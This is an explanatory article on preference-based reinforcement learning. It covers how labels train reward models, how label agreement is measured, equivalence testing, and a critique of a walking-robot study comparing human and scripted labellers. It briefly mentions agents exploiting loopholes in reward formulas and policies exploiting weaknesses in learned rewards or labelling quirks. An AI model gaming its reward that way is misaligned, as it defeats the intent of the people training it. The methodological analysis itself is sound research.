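# Label agreement and policy performance in preference-based reinforcement learning

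## Preference-based reinforcement learning and the claim about label agreement

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a language model, from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually adjusts its policy (the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it observes into what it does) to collect more reward. Somebody has to write the reward function first, which is easy for a game with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two harder examples, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Nobody knows exactly what formula over a robot's sensors would work for these chores, and a formula that roughly captures the task often has a loophole that the agent exploits. People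 who could not write the formula can usually still recognise the better of two attempts.

Much of the research on this method, though, uses a program instead of people to give the judgements. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, a study from Apple, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested whether that substitution is sound. One of their conclusions is that the program and the people need not agree strongly for the resulting policies to perform alike. The meaning of that conclusion depends on how the method turns judgements into behaviour.

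### The training loop

The policy starts acting before it has learned anything about the task, so its movements are random or come from a preliminary phase that rewards only variety. The algorithm stores this behaviour and extracts short stretches of it, called segments. Christiano and colleagues used segments of one to two seconds.

Next the algorithm picks pairs of segments to show to a labeller. Labels are scarce, so many versions train several reward models and pick the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. Christiano and colleagues called their version of this method a crude approximation and found that it made the results worse on some tasks. The labeller answers that the first segment is better, that the second is better, that they tie, or that they can't be compared. The algorithm discards pairs that the labeller can't compare.

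Supervised learning then fits a reward model to all the labels collected so far. The reward model is a neural network that assigns a number to each step of behaviour. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy, using these numbers in place of the missing reward function. The improved policy produces new behaviour, which supplies new pairs, and the cycle repeats.

The reward model reduces the amount of human labelling the method needs. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair, and a whole experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Because the reward model scored everything else, a label, whether correct or mistaken, can affect the reward for a great deal of behaviour that no labeller looked at.

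### From a comparison to a reward

A label says which segment is better and nothing about by how much. To get numbers out of such answers, nearly all work in the field uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's output when the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the sums of these outputs over the first and the second segment. The model sets the probability that a labeller prefers the first segment at

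$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the sums. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Let $y$ be 1 if the labeller preferred the first segment, 0 if the second, and ½ for a tie. Training adjusts the reward model to make the cross-entropy loss, added up over all labelled pairs, as small as possible:

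$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \big[\, y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-y) \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\big].$$

Suppose a simulated figure walks in both clips of a pair, and the current reward model gives the first clip a total of 2.0 and the second a total of 1.0. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first clip is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the labeller prefers the first clip, the loss on this pair is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeller prefers the second, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31. If the labeller judges the pair a tie, the loss is 0.81.

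The slope of the loss with respect to $R_1 - R_2$ is $P - y$, and its size determines how strongly each label affects the reward model. With $P = 0.73$, a vote for the first clip widens the gap between $R_1$ and $R_2$ with a strength of 0.27. A vote for the second clip narrows it with a strength of 0.73, and a tie narrows it with a strength of 0.23. A vote against the model's prediction therefore has 2.7 times the effect of a vote that confirms it, and this ratio grows with the model's confidence. The larger effect is desirable when the labeller is right, but it applies equally when the labeller has made a mistake.

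Christiano and colleagues softened this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the example, this lowers the prediction only from 0.73 to 0.71, but it keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95. The loss from a single contrary label, which would otherwise have no upper limit, therefore cannot exceed about 3.0, however far apart the pair's predicted rewards are.

### People, scripted teachers and AI labellers

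The loss contains no term for who gave the label. In practice, labels come from three kinds of labeller, who differ in what they know.

Preference-based reinforcement learning was made for tasks that people can judge but that have no reward function. However, people are slow and inconsistent. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, list fatigue, distraction, misunderstood instructions and differences of opinion among the factors that shape human labels.

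A scripted teacher is a program with access to the task reward, the hand-written score that defines a benchmark task. It sums that reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger total. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) thought this too perfect to stand in for a person, so they built faulty variants in *B-Pref*. One reverses a tenth of its answers, another draws its answers at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, and a third gives more weight to the end of the segment. Others declare a tie when the two totals are close, or skip the pair when neither segment earns enough reward. Reversing answers at a fixed rate treats every pair as equally difficult. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead models teachers who err more often when two segments look alike.

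An AI labeller is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, that compares two behaviours using a description of the goal. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) prompted a vision-language model first to describe how well each of two images of a simulated scene met the goal, and then to turn that description into a label. They discarded pairs the model could not separate and left the rest of the loop and the loss unchanged. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri (2026) has a vision-language model rank lists of images and reports policies about as good as those from pairwise labels. In language-model training, the two behaviours are two answers to the same prompt. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) traces AI labels in this setting to Bai and colleagues (2022), who combined a language model's judgements of harmlessness with human judgements of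 helpfulness.

Scripted teachers and AI labellers are both called "synthetic", which makes it easy to confuse results about them. A scripted teacher labels using the task reward, so it can be used only where someone has already written one. An AI labeller needs no task reward and can work on a real task, but it can misjudge what it is shown. Metcalf and colleagues compared people with a scripted teacher, so whether their conclusion holds for AI labellers needs to be tested separately.

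The scripted teacher's answer is not always right either. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024), the best AI labeller matched the scripted teacher on only about 70% of pairs. The paper attributes part of the disagreement to the scripted teacher, which prefers the attempt with the higher reward however small the difference, even when a person or a language model would call the two equally good.

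Researchers rely on synthetic labels partly because human labels take so much work to collect. For three tasks, Metcalf and colleagues needed 2,033 participants who gave 138 judgements each on average, about 280,000 in total, because 50 people looked at every pair. A scripted teacher answers immediately, for free, and in the same way every time. If its labels derive from a known reward, experimenters can also measure how much of that reward the trained policy earns, which they can't do when the labels come from people. Researchers still use scripted teachers. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe them as common practice in evaluation, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses only scripted teachers in its main experiments, with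 an additional test on crowd labels in the appendix.

For language models, the argument is mostly about money. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human-labelled example at about $1.30 and that of a synthetic one at one to two cents, including the cost of generating the text. The human figure is an estimate from a single earlier data collection, but even a fairly large error in it would leave a wide gap. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that academic studies find synthetic preference data comparable to human data, but that the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage.

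### Online and offline training

The loop described above is online because the policy gathers new behaviour as it learns, and the labeller judges pairs drawn from that behaviour. Offline training starts from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. The labeller compares segments from this dataset, the reward model assigns a reward to every recorded step, and the policy learns from these steps and rewards without acting in the environment.

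Whether labels are collected online or offline matters for any comparison of labellers. Online, two policies that start out identical but learn from different labellers soon behave differently, so after the first round the labellers are judging different pairs. Labellers can also mark down bad behaviour after the policy learns it. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh feedback during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Offline, both labellers can judge the same pairs, which makes the comparison cleaner, but neither can respond to what the policy does later.

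### What the claim asserts

According to the abstract of the Metcalf study, strong agreement between human and synthetic labels "is not necessary for similar policy performance". The full argument gives an example, "(e.g., run)", which comes from one of three tasks for a simulated walking figure, after a single round of labelling. The study also advises practitioners to measure the quality of their labels, which suggests that quality does make a difference.

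Label agreement is unnecessary for similar policy performance if policies sometimes perform similarly without it. One sound case is enough to establish this, however many other experiments find that disagreement does harm. In a sound case, the two label sources disagree on many of the training pairs, and the resulting policies perform similarly on a measure that would have detected a difference. A case proves very little if the training was so short that any labels would have led to the same score.

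It is easy to hear more in it than that. Four statements are worth keeping apart:

1. Strong agreement is not necessary. At least once, two label sources agreed weakly and produced policies that performed alike.
2. Agreement is irrelevant. Change how far the labels agree, hold everything else fixed, and performance stays the same.
3. Weak agreement is safe. Anyone who finds that two label sources agree weakly can still expect similar policies from them.
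4. Agreement does not predict performance on average. Across many tasks and labellers, closer agreement does not go with more similar policies.

Metcalf and colleagues claim only that strong agreement is not necessary. Some agreement still matters. If every label is reversed, the same loss yields the same reward with its sign flipped, so the policy learns to do the opposite of the task. Much less disagreement can also hurt performance. When Lee and colleagues had a scripted teacher reverse one answer in ten, so that it agreed with the exact teacher on about 90% of pairs, the two algorithms they tested often performed poorly.

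Completely reversed labels also show that weak agreement is not always safe. Practitioners have a narrower concern, which is whether the moderate agreement that people and programs usually reach is good enough for the task at hand. A single success cannot establish that, so they need a record of how often cases with moderate agreement go wrong, and how badly.

Testing whether label agreement predicts policy performance on average would require measuring both across many tasks and many labellers, and three walking tasks are far too few. Such a relationship would be compatible with the claim as written, just as degrees predict earnings even though plenty of people earn well without one. Any correlation would need careful interpretation, because an easy task could both raise agreement and improve the policies without either causing the other.

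### From label to score

All four statements compare a quantity measured at the start of training with one measured at the end, and there are many steps in between. Suppose a person prefers the clip in which the figure walks upright, while the scripted teacher selects the one in which it moves faster. The dataset then contains a 0 instead of a 1, which pushes the reward model in the opposite direction. Labels on similar pairs may outweigh an isolated lapse, but if the person prefers upright walking every time, the reward model will learn to reward posture.

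Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model is fitted to comparisons but then used to train an agent, and that this mismatch can produce a worse policy than the fit would suggest. Conversely, two reward models may rank many falls differently but give their highest reward to the same gait, in which case the resulting policies can be much alike. A small error about the behaviour that earns the most reward can lead to a very different policy. In online training, the labeller then judges pairs produced by that altered policy and may correct the error or add to it.

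The last step is to score the policy. The Metcalf experiments use the task reward, which is the same formula the scripted teacher used to choose its labels. Walking well in ways the formula leaves out does not raise a policy's score.

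## How label agreement and policy similarity are measured

The simplest measure of label agreement is the matching rate, the share of pairs on which two sources give the same label. Metcalf and colleagues report this rate, comparing the scripted teacher's label with the majority label of 50 people. Two labellers who guess at random between two options would match on about half the pairs, so a rate of 50% is no better than chance.

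Two labellers who are each right on 80% of pairs match on only 68% of them if their mistakes are independent. They are both right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, where their labels match because there are only two options. They would match on 100% of pairs if they made all their mistakes on the same pairs, and on 60% if they never erred on the same pair. A high matching rate can therefore come from shared errors.

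### Kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects the matching rate for chance. Write $p_o$ for the matching rate, and $p_A(k)$ and $p_B(k)$ for how often labellers A and B use label $k$. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_A(k)\, p_B(k),$$

where $p_e$ is the matching rate that two people with these habits would reach if they labelled without looking. Kappa is 0 at that level and 1 for perfect agreement. If the two 80% labellers each prefer the first segment half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.18/0.5, or 0.36.

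Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several labellers per pair. If $n$ people label pair $i$ and $n_{ik}$ of them give label $k$, the share of agreeing couples among them is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1).$$

Fleiss' kappa replaces $p_o$ with the average of $P_i$, and $p_e$ with $\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the overall share of label $k$. When 50 people split 40 to 10, $P_i$ is 0.67, so a crowd can produce a clear majority label and still have a low kappa. A common scale from 1977 calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, but these terms do not predict how well a policy will train on the labels.

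Kappa can be close to zero even when annotators agree on most labels, if nearly all the labels fall into one category. In a check of the test materials for *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 97.75% of judgements, but they used one category so often that the expected chance agreement was 97.77%, which gives a kappa of −0.010. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports 92.6% agreement with a kappa of 0.067. It also reports a variant of kappa that treats all categories as equally common, which is 0.853. Preference labels mostly avoid this problem, because each position is preferred about half the time when the order of the two behaviours is random.

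Randomising the order of the options can lower measured agreement if the labels record position. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people compare two chatbot answers, either as text or as synthetic speech, and varied which answer came first. A statistic related to kappa, computed on the raw position labels, was close to zero (0.03 for text and 0.01 for speech), partly because two people who preferred the same answer but got it in different positions gave opposite labels. Labels need to refer to the behaviour itself before they are compared.

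### Ties

Suppose a person and a scripted teacher agree on 72.5% of the pairs where both pick a winner. If the person calls 20% of all pairs a tie and the scripted teacher never does, those pairs all count as mismatches, and overall agreement is 0.8 × 72.5%, or 58%. It could not exceed 80% even if the two agreed on every winner. If winners are split evenly between the two positions, kappa is 0.45 on the pairs without ties and 0.30 on all pairs.

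Studies handle ties differently. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) excluded comparisons where either person was indifferent, and *SpeechCritic* (2026) gave its raters no tie option for the overall verdict. In the Metcalf study, the crowd could declare ties but the scripted teacher declared none in the first round, so the rate at which their labels match is lower over all pairs than over pairs without ties.

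Weighted kappa is a compromise that puts the labels in order (first better, tie, second better) and penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two labels. A reversed preference therefore counts four times as much as a disagreement between a tie and a preference. In the example above, weighted kappa is 0.40. *UDHRBench* (2026) used this version for three-level ratings of language-model answers and found 81.9% exact agreement and a weighted kappa of 0.80.

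### How far people agree with one another

The usual human benchmarks come from OpenAI's early work on language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used pairs of summaries, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, covered a broad mix of user requests. Among newer studies, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs. *SpeechCritic* collected judgements of spoken translations, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compared pairs of arguments for persuasiveness.

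| Source | Who is compared | Options | Matching rate | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | authors with one another | 4 | about 60% | 0.47 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | authors with hired labellers, on summaries | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | labellers with researchers | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | researchers with one another | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
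| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | labellers who supplied training data | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | labellers who supplied none | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | experts with one another | 2 | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| *SpeechCritic* | raters, Japanese test set | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
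| *SpeechCritic* | raters, Spanish test set | 2 | 64% | 0.29 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | participants with one another | 2 | 56% | 0.12 |

The last column assumes that people use all options equally often. The *SpeechCritic* rates are calculated from its counts of unanimous and two-to-one verdicts. After correcting for chance, 60% agreement among four options is almost the same as 73% among two. The newer figures are no higher than the old ones. Subject matter explains some of the spread. The experts in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts.

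Agreement with a majority label is not comparable with agreement between two individuals, because a majority vote cancels some individual mistakes, which makes it easier to match. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the 71.4% rate at which experts match one another as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels, but a model can exceed it. If three people are each right on 80% of pairs and make independent mistakes, they match one another on 68%, while a labeller who is always right matches each of them on 80% and their majority on about 90%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people matched one another on only 56% of pairs, and an AI labeller matched their majority on 72%. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on dementia care, reports a similar pattern, with a kappa of 0.52 among people and 0.64 between an AI labeller and their majority. Neither result shows that the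 AI labeller judges better than a person. The same caution applies to the Metcalf study. If the scripted teacher's labels reflected what the crowd values, they should match the majority of 50 people far more often than two people match each other, except on pairs so close that the crowd splits evenly.

### What one matching rate can hide

A person and a scripted teacher who agree on 75% of pairs may disagree on the other 25% for different reasons. Those pairs may be near-ties, where the two segments are so similar that either label is reasonable. The person may want exactly what the task reward measures but make random mistakes. Or the person may consistently value something else, such as an upright posture.

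Collecting more labels per pair helps to separate random mistakes from consistent disagreement with the scripted teacher. If nine people each mislabel a random 25% of pairs, their majority vote matches the teacher on 95%. But if posture and speed conflict on a quarter of the pairs, and everyone favours posture while the teacher favours speed, agreement stays at 75% however many people vote. Extra votes also do little to raise agreement on near-ties, but leaving those pairs out raises the overall rate.

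In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, most of the disagreement over labels looks like mistakes. Single labellers matched the researchers on 72% of pairs, and the most common of three labels matched on 77%. The second figure would have been about 78% if the only cause of disagreement were independent mistakes, made equally often by labellers and researchers. Agreement among the researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on pairs they had discussed. Discussion resolves disagreement more easily when people have overlooked something than when they want different things.

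In the speech study, the disagreement between speech and text ratings is closer to a consistent difference. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers rather than the raters. One rater's reliability $\rho$ was 0.31 for speech and 0.24 for text. Averaging over $k$ raters raises it to $k\rho / (1 + (k-1)\rho)$, which gives 0.81 and 0.74 for about nine raters. The averaged speech and text ratings favoured the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts, barely better than chance. Near-ties account for some of this disagreement, since the two groups agreed more often on prompts with a larger gap in ratings. The reliability figures also describe ratings of single answers, and the difference between two answers to one prompt may be noisier. But the effect of hearing an answer instead of reading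 it varied between prompts by more than chance would explain.

### Weighting agreement by the quality gap

Some mismatches matter more than others. Let $g_i$ be the difference in quality between the two segments of pair $i$, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. A gap-weighted matching rate is

$$A_g = \frac{\sum_i |g_i|\, m_i}{\sum_i |g_i|}.$$

If two labellers disagree on 30 of 100 pairs, their raw matching rate is 70%. If 60 of those pairs have a gap of 1 and 40 have a gap of 10, the rate weighted by gap is 93% when all 30 disagreements fall on small-gap pairs and 35% when they all fall on large-gap pairs.

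Researchers can get similar information by splitting the pairs into bands. Broukhim and colleagues sorted prompts by how far apart an AI labeller rated the two answers. A single human rating matched the full panel's choice on 76–78% of prompts in the band with the widest gaps and on about half in the band with the narrowest. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people agreed with one another on 58% of pairs whether the AI labeller had scored the arguments close together or far apart. Either near-ties were not the main source of disagreement, or the AI labeller's gaps were a poor guide to which pairs people found close.

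Weighting agreement by the quality gap between two segments requires a measure of quality, and in simulated control the obvious candidate is the task reward. Two segments that earn the same task reward then get a weight of zero, even if the simulated figure walks upright in one and crawls in the other. Gap-weighted agreement therefore discounts near-ties well but can miss a consistent difference in labelers' values altogether.

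### Whose yardstick

Scoring policies by task reward favours the policy trained on the scripted teacher's labels, because those labels come from the same formula as the reward. If the policy trained on human labels scores as well, the result is more convincing because the measure was biased against it. If it scores lower, the people may have labelled badly, or they may have taught the policy something that the formula does not reward.

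Human judges bring the opposite bias. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to have the same people train and evaluate a model, because the model may have learned to exploit quirks of the labelling process. The InstructGPT evaluation therefore also used judges who had supplied no training data, and they still preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 models by a wide margin. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. The drop is small, but all of these labellers came through the same two hiring channels. A fair comparison between human and scripted labels would report both the task reward and the judgments of people who labelled none of the training pairs.

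Summary scores can also make policies look more or less alike than they are. The win rate in *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025) leaves out ties. If judges call 70% of comparisons a tie and split the rest 60 to 40, this kind of win rate is 60%, although one system wins 18% of all comparisons and loses 12%. The Metcalf study averages normalized return over all of training, so a policy that stays at 0.6 gets the same score as one that climbs steadily from 0.3 to 0.9.

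### Floors and ceilings

A measure has a floor effect when every policy scores near the bottom, as happens after very short training. Dividing by the return of a policy trained directly on the task reward does not fix this, because that policy has also learned little by then, so all the ratios are close to 1. A measure has a ceiling effect when the task is so easy that any sensible reward leads to nearly the maximum score.

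Statistical tests do not detect when questions are too easy to reveal differences between models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested whether eight language models at the ceiling of its measure were equivalent. Passing such a test shows that the models are equal on those questions, but harder questions might still separate them.

A control can show whether the measure is sensitive enough to detect differences. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differ in how they route text through their subnetworks, and found several designs about equally good. It also included a different kind of router, which did clearly better on the same measure, so the similarity of the others was not due to an insensitive measure. For preference labels, the natural control is a policy trained on random labels. If it scores as well as the policies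 trained on human and scripted labels, the similarity between those policies is not evidence about label agreement.

### Testing for equivalence

Two training runs can produce very different results even when they differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and early exploration. Scoring each finished policy over more episodes measures that policy more precisely but doesn't reduce the variation between runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, make the same point about larger test sets for image models.

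With few runs, an ordinary significance test often finds no difference, but this doesn't show that there is none, because the test may have been too weak to detect it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, looked at 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them had concluded that there was no effect because a result was nonsignificant.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before the experiment, the researchers choose a margin $\delta$, the smallest difference in performance that would matter to them. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large and try to reject this assumption. In practice, they compute a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two averages,

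$$(\bar x_A - \bar x_B) \pm t \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs per label source, $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $t$ comes from the t distribution. The policies count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) applied this to trained control policies with a margin of 3 percentage points of success rate, fixed in advance. It declares a difference if the interval lies entirely outside the margin and otherwise calls the result inconclusive.

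Two systems can pass an equivalence test even when there is a measurable difference between them. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) found an interval of 0.002 to 0.229 points for the difference between two systems on a five-point rating scale. The interval is just above zero but within the chosen margin of 0.25, so the systems passed. The result depends heavily on the margin. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, 5 of 10 pairs of models were equivalent at the strictest margin, and all 10 were at a slightly wider one. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the results can often get the answer they want.

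Small experiments rarely pass an equivalence test. Suppose ten policies trained on human labels and ten trained on scripted labels have the same average normalized return, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs in each group. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.078 to 0.078, so the test fails at a margin of 0.05. According to Lakens, a margin of half a standard deviation requires about 70 observations per group for an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, and here each observation is a complete training run. By his approximate formula, ten runs per group give that chance only if the margin is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, or 0.13 in this example. Knopov and Shvai had the same problem with two runs per method. Their two methods differed by no more than 0.006, but at a margin of 0.01 the design had roughly a 3% chance of passing, and they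 would have needed about 12 runs per method for an 80% chance.

Metcalf and colleagues used ten seeds and did not run an equivalence test. A direct test of their claim would first use a few pilot runs to estimate the variation between seeds, then calculate how many runs the chosen equivalence margin requires. The runs should also use new sets of labels, because repeating seeds on one set does not measure how much the result depends on who gave the labels.

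## The walking-robot experiment behind the claim

Metcalf and colleagues ran their experiment on the walker, a simulated two-legged figure from the DeepMind Control suite, a standard set of benchmark tasks. The figure had to stand, walk or run. According to *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), the standing reward combines terms for keeping the torso upright and above a minimum height, and the walking and running rewards add a term for forward speed. None of these terms measures how the legs move or whether the gait looks natural.

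For each task, the researchers trained one policy on the task reward, one on a scripted teacher's labels and one on labels from a crowd. All three used the soft actor-critic learning algorithm. The policy trained on the task reward is the reference, and another policy's normalized return is its return divided by the reference policy's. The researchers used ten random seeds and trained each policy for 500,000 steps. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so each policy had about 500 attempts at its task.

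### Collecting the labels

For the first 10,000 steps, the policies received no information about the task. They acted at random for 1,000 steps and then explored for 9,000. The first round of labelling came at step 10,000, and nine more followed, one every 20,000 steps. The last was at step 190,000, after which the policies trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels.

In each round the crowd saw 200 pairs of clips. Fifty people read a description of the task and compared each pair. They could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or answer that they could not tell. The majority answer became the label, and the researchers dropped pairs where that answer was "cannot tell" (at most 27 in any round). They trained the reward model on 100 of the remaining pairs, for a total of 1,000 labels per policy over the ten rounds. The participants came from 46 countries through an internal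 crowdsourcing platform that kept them anonymous, so their experience with robots or simulations is unknown.

The ten runs apparently shared one set of crowd-labelled pairs per task and round. Collecting 50 votes on each of 200 pairs, over ten rounds and three tasks, would take 300,000 judgements, which is close to the study's total of about 280,000. The researchers then drew ten random subsets of 100 pairs from each set, and any two subsets share at least half their pairs on average. The ten runs are therefore weak evidence of how the results would change with a different crowd or different clips.

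The reward model also used REED, a technique from *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023). REED trains part of the reward model to predict the state that follows each action, using all of the policy's behaviour so far. It then fits a simple layer on top to the preference labels. With only 50 scripted labels on the walking task, REED raised normalized return from 0.21 to 0.66. A reward model that learns so much from unlabelled behaviour may depend less on who gave the labels, so the experiment's results might not carry over to simpler methods.

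### The first round

At step 10,000 the policies for all three tasks were still identical, so the crowd judged the same 200 pairs three times, once each as examples of standing, walking and running. After the researchers removed 27 pairs, the scripted teacher labelled the rest. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because both label sources judged the same behaviour. The researchers fitted reward models to each set of labels, used those models to train policies for 20,000 steps, and measured normalized return.

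| Task | Matching rate | Return, human labels | Return, scripted labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Walk | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Run | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

The claim that strong agreement is unnecessary comes only from the last row, running, where people and the scripted teacher matched least often but the two policies scored almost the same. On standing and walking, the labels matched more often, but the scores differed more. These two tasks suggest that matching rates of 0.71 and 0.75 are not enough to ensure similar policies.

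Both of the larger differences favoured the human labels, even though the experiment measured performance by task reward, which is biased towards the scripted teacher. The first round therefore does not support the concern that scripted teachers make a method look better than it would with real people.

Across the three tasks, a higher matching rate went with a larger difference in return. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that tasks that are easier for the policy are also easier for people to judge, and that human labels help more on those tasks. But standing, which they describe as the easiest task for the learning algorithm, came second to walking on both measures. Two unrelated rankings of three tasks also have a one in six chance of being identical. The matching rates are imprecise too, because with 173 pairs the margin of error is about 0.07 either way, which is more than the difference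 between standing and walking.

### Had the reference policy learned to run?

A normalized return near 1 indicates successful learning only if the reference has learned something too. At step 30,000, each policy had completed about 30 episodes, and the study's averages suggest that the reference could still hardly run.

Over the first 190,000 steps, normalized return on running averaged 0.40 with human labels and 0.42 with scripted ones. If it was close to 1 for the first 30,000 steps, it must have averaged only about 0.3 over the next 160,000. The reference seems to have begun to run at some point after step 30,000 and outperformed both of the other policies. Those policies could instead have become worse at running, for instance because later labels misled the reward model, but this seems less likely because the same decline happened with the scripted teacher, whose labels always follow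 the task reward.

Scores on this running task go up to 1,000. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an algorithm that learned very little scored 31 after 500,000 steps, while four others scored between 493 and 649. If the reference also scored 31 at step 30,000, a difference of 0.05 in normalized return would be less than two points. With a reference score of 561, it would be 28 points.

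On standing and walking, normalized returns were well below 1 by step 30,000, so the reference was earning higher returns by then. This left room for scores to differ between label sources, and they did. The label sources led to similar scores only on running, where the scores were probably least informative.

The running score may still have depended somewhat on the labels, though. In another part of the study, policies trained on the pairs that divided the crowd most scored 0.87 on running, compared with 1.01 for policies trained on randomly selected pairs. The difference could be real or noise, and the table of first-round results gives no standard deviations to help decide. A control group of policies trained on random labels would have been more informative.

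### Ties in the first round

The matching rate of 0.58 on running counts ties as mismatches, and only the crowd declared ties, so people and the scripted teacher preferred opposite clips on fewer than 42% of pairs. If 20% of pairs were ties, for example, 72.5% agreement on the rest would give a matching rate of 58%. The study plots the distribution of ties without reporting their number, but describes their share as similar on all three tasks. Ties can therefore explain part of the low matching rate on running, but not most of the gap between running and walking.

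Metcalf and colleagues think the ties may also be why human labels did better at this stage. After 10,000 steps of exploration, the figure mostly flails, and a person often sees neither of two clips as better. The scripted teacher still picks one based on a small difference in reward, and the reward model is then trained to fit that preference. When a person labels the pair a tie, training instead pulls the two predicted rewards together.

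This explanation is plausible, but the study does not test it. The researchers could have tested it by leaving out the tied pairs, or by using a scripted teacher that declares a tie when two totals are close, which the benchmark by Lee and colleagues already included. If the explanation is right, it also changes how the first round bears on the claim, because disagreement about ties would have improved the policies on standing and walking, and it would matter a good deal which labels a policy is trained on.

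### Selecting pairs by agreement

Because each pair had 50 votes, the researchers could also test whether labels that people agree on are better to train on. They gave each pair a score from 0, when the votes are evenly spread, to 1, when they are unanimous. With two options, a vote of 40 to 10 scores about 0.4, and most first-round pairs scored lower. The researchers then trained policies on the 100 pairs with the highest scores, the 100 with the lowest, or a random 100, again with one round of labels and up to step 30,000.

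| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

According to the abstract, training on high-agreement examples does not meaningfully improve performance. On the walking task, it lowered the return from 0.87 to 0.56. Training on the pairs with the lowest agreement produced the worst policies on all three tasks, as one would expect if many of their labels were close to random.

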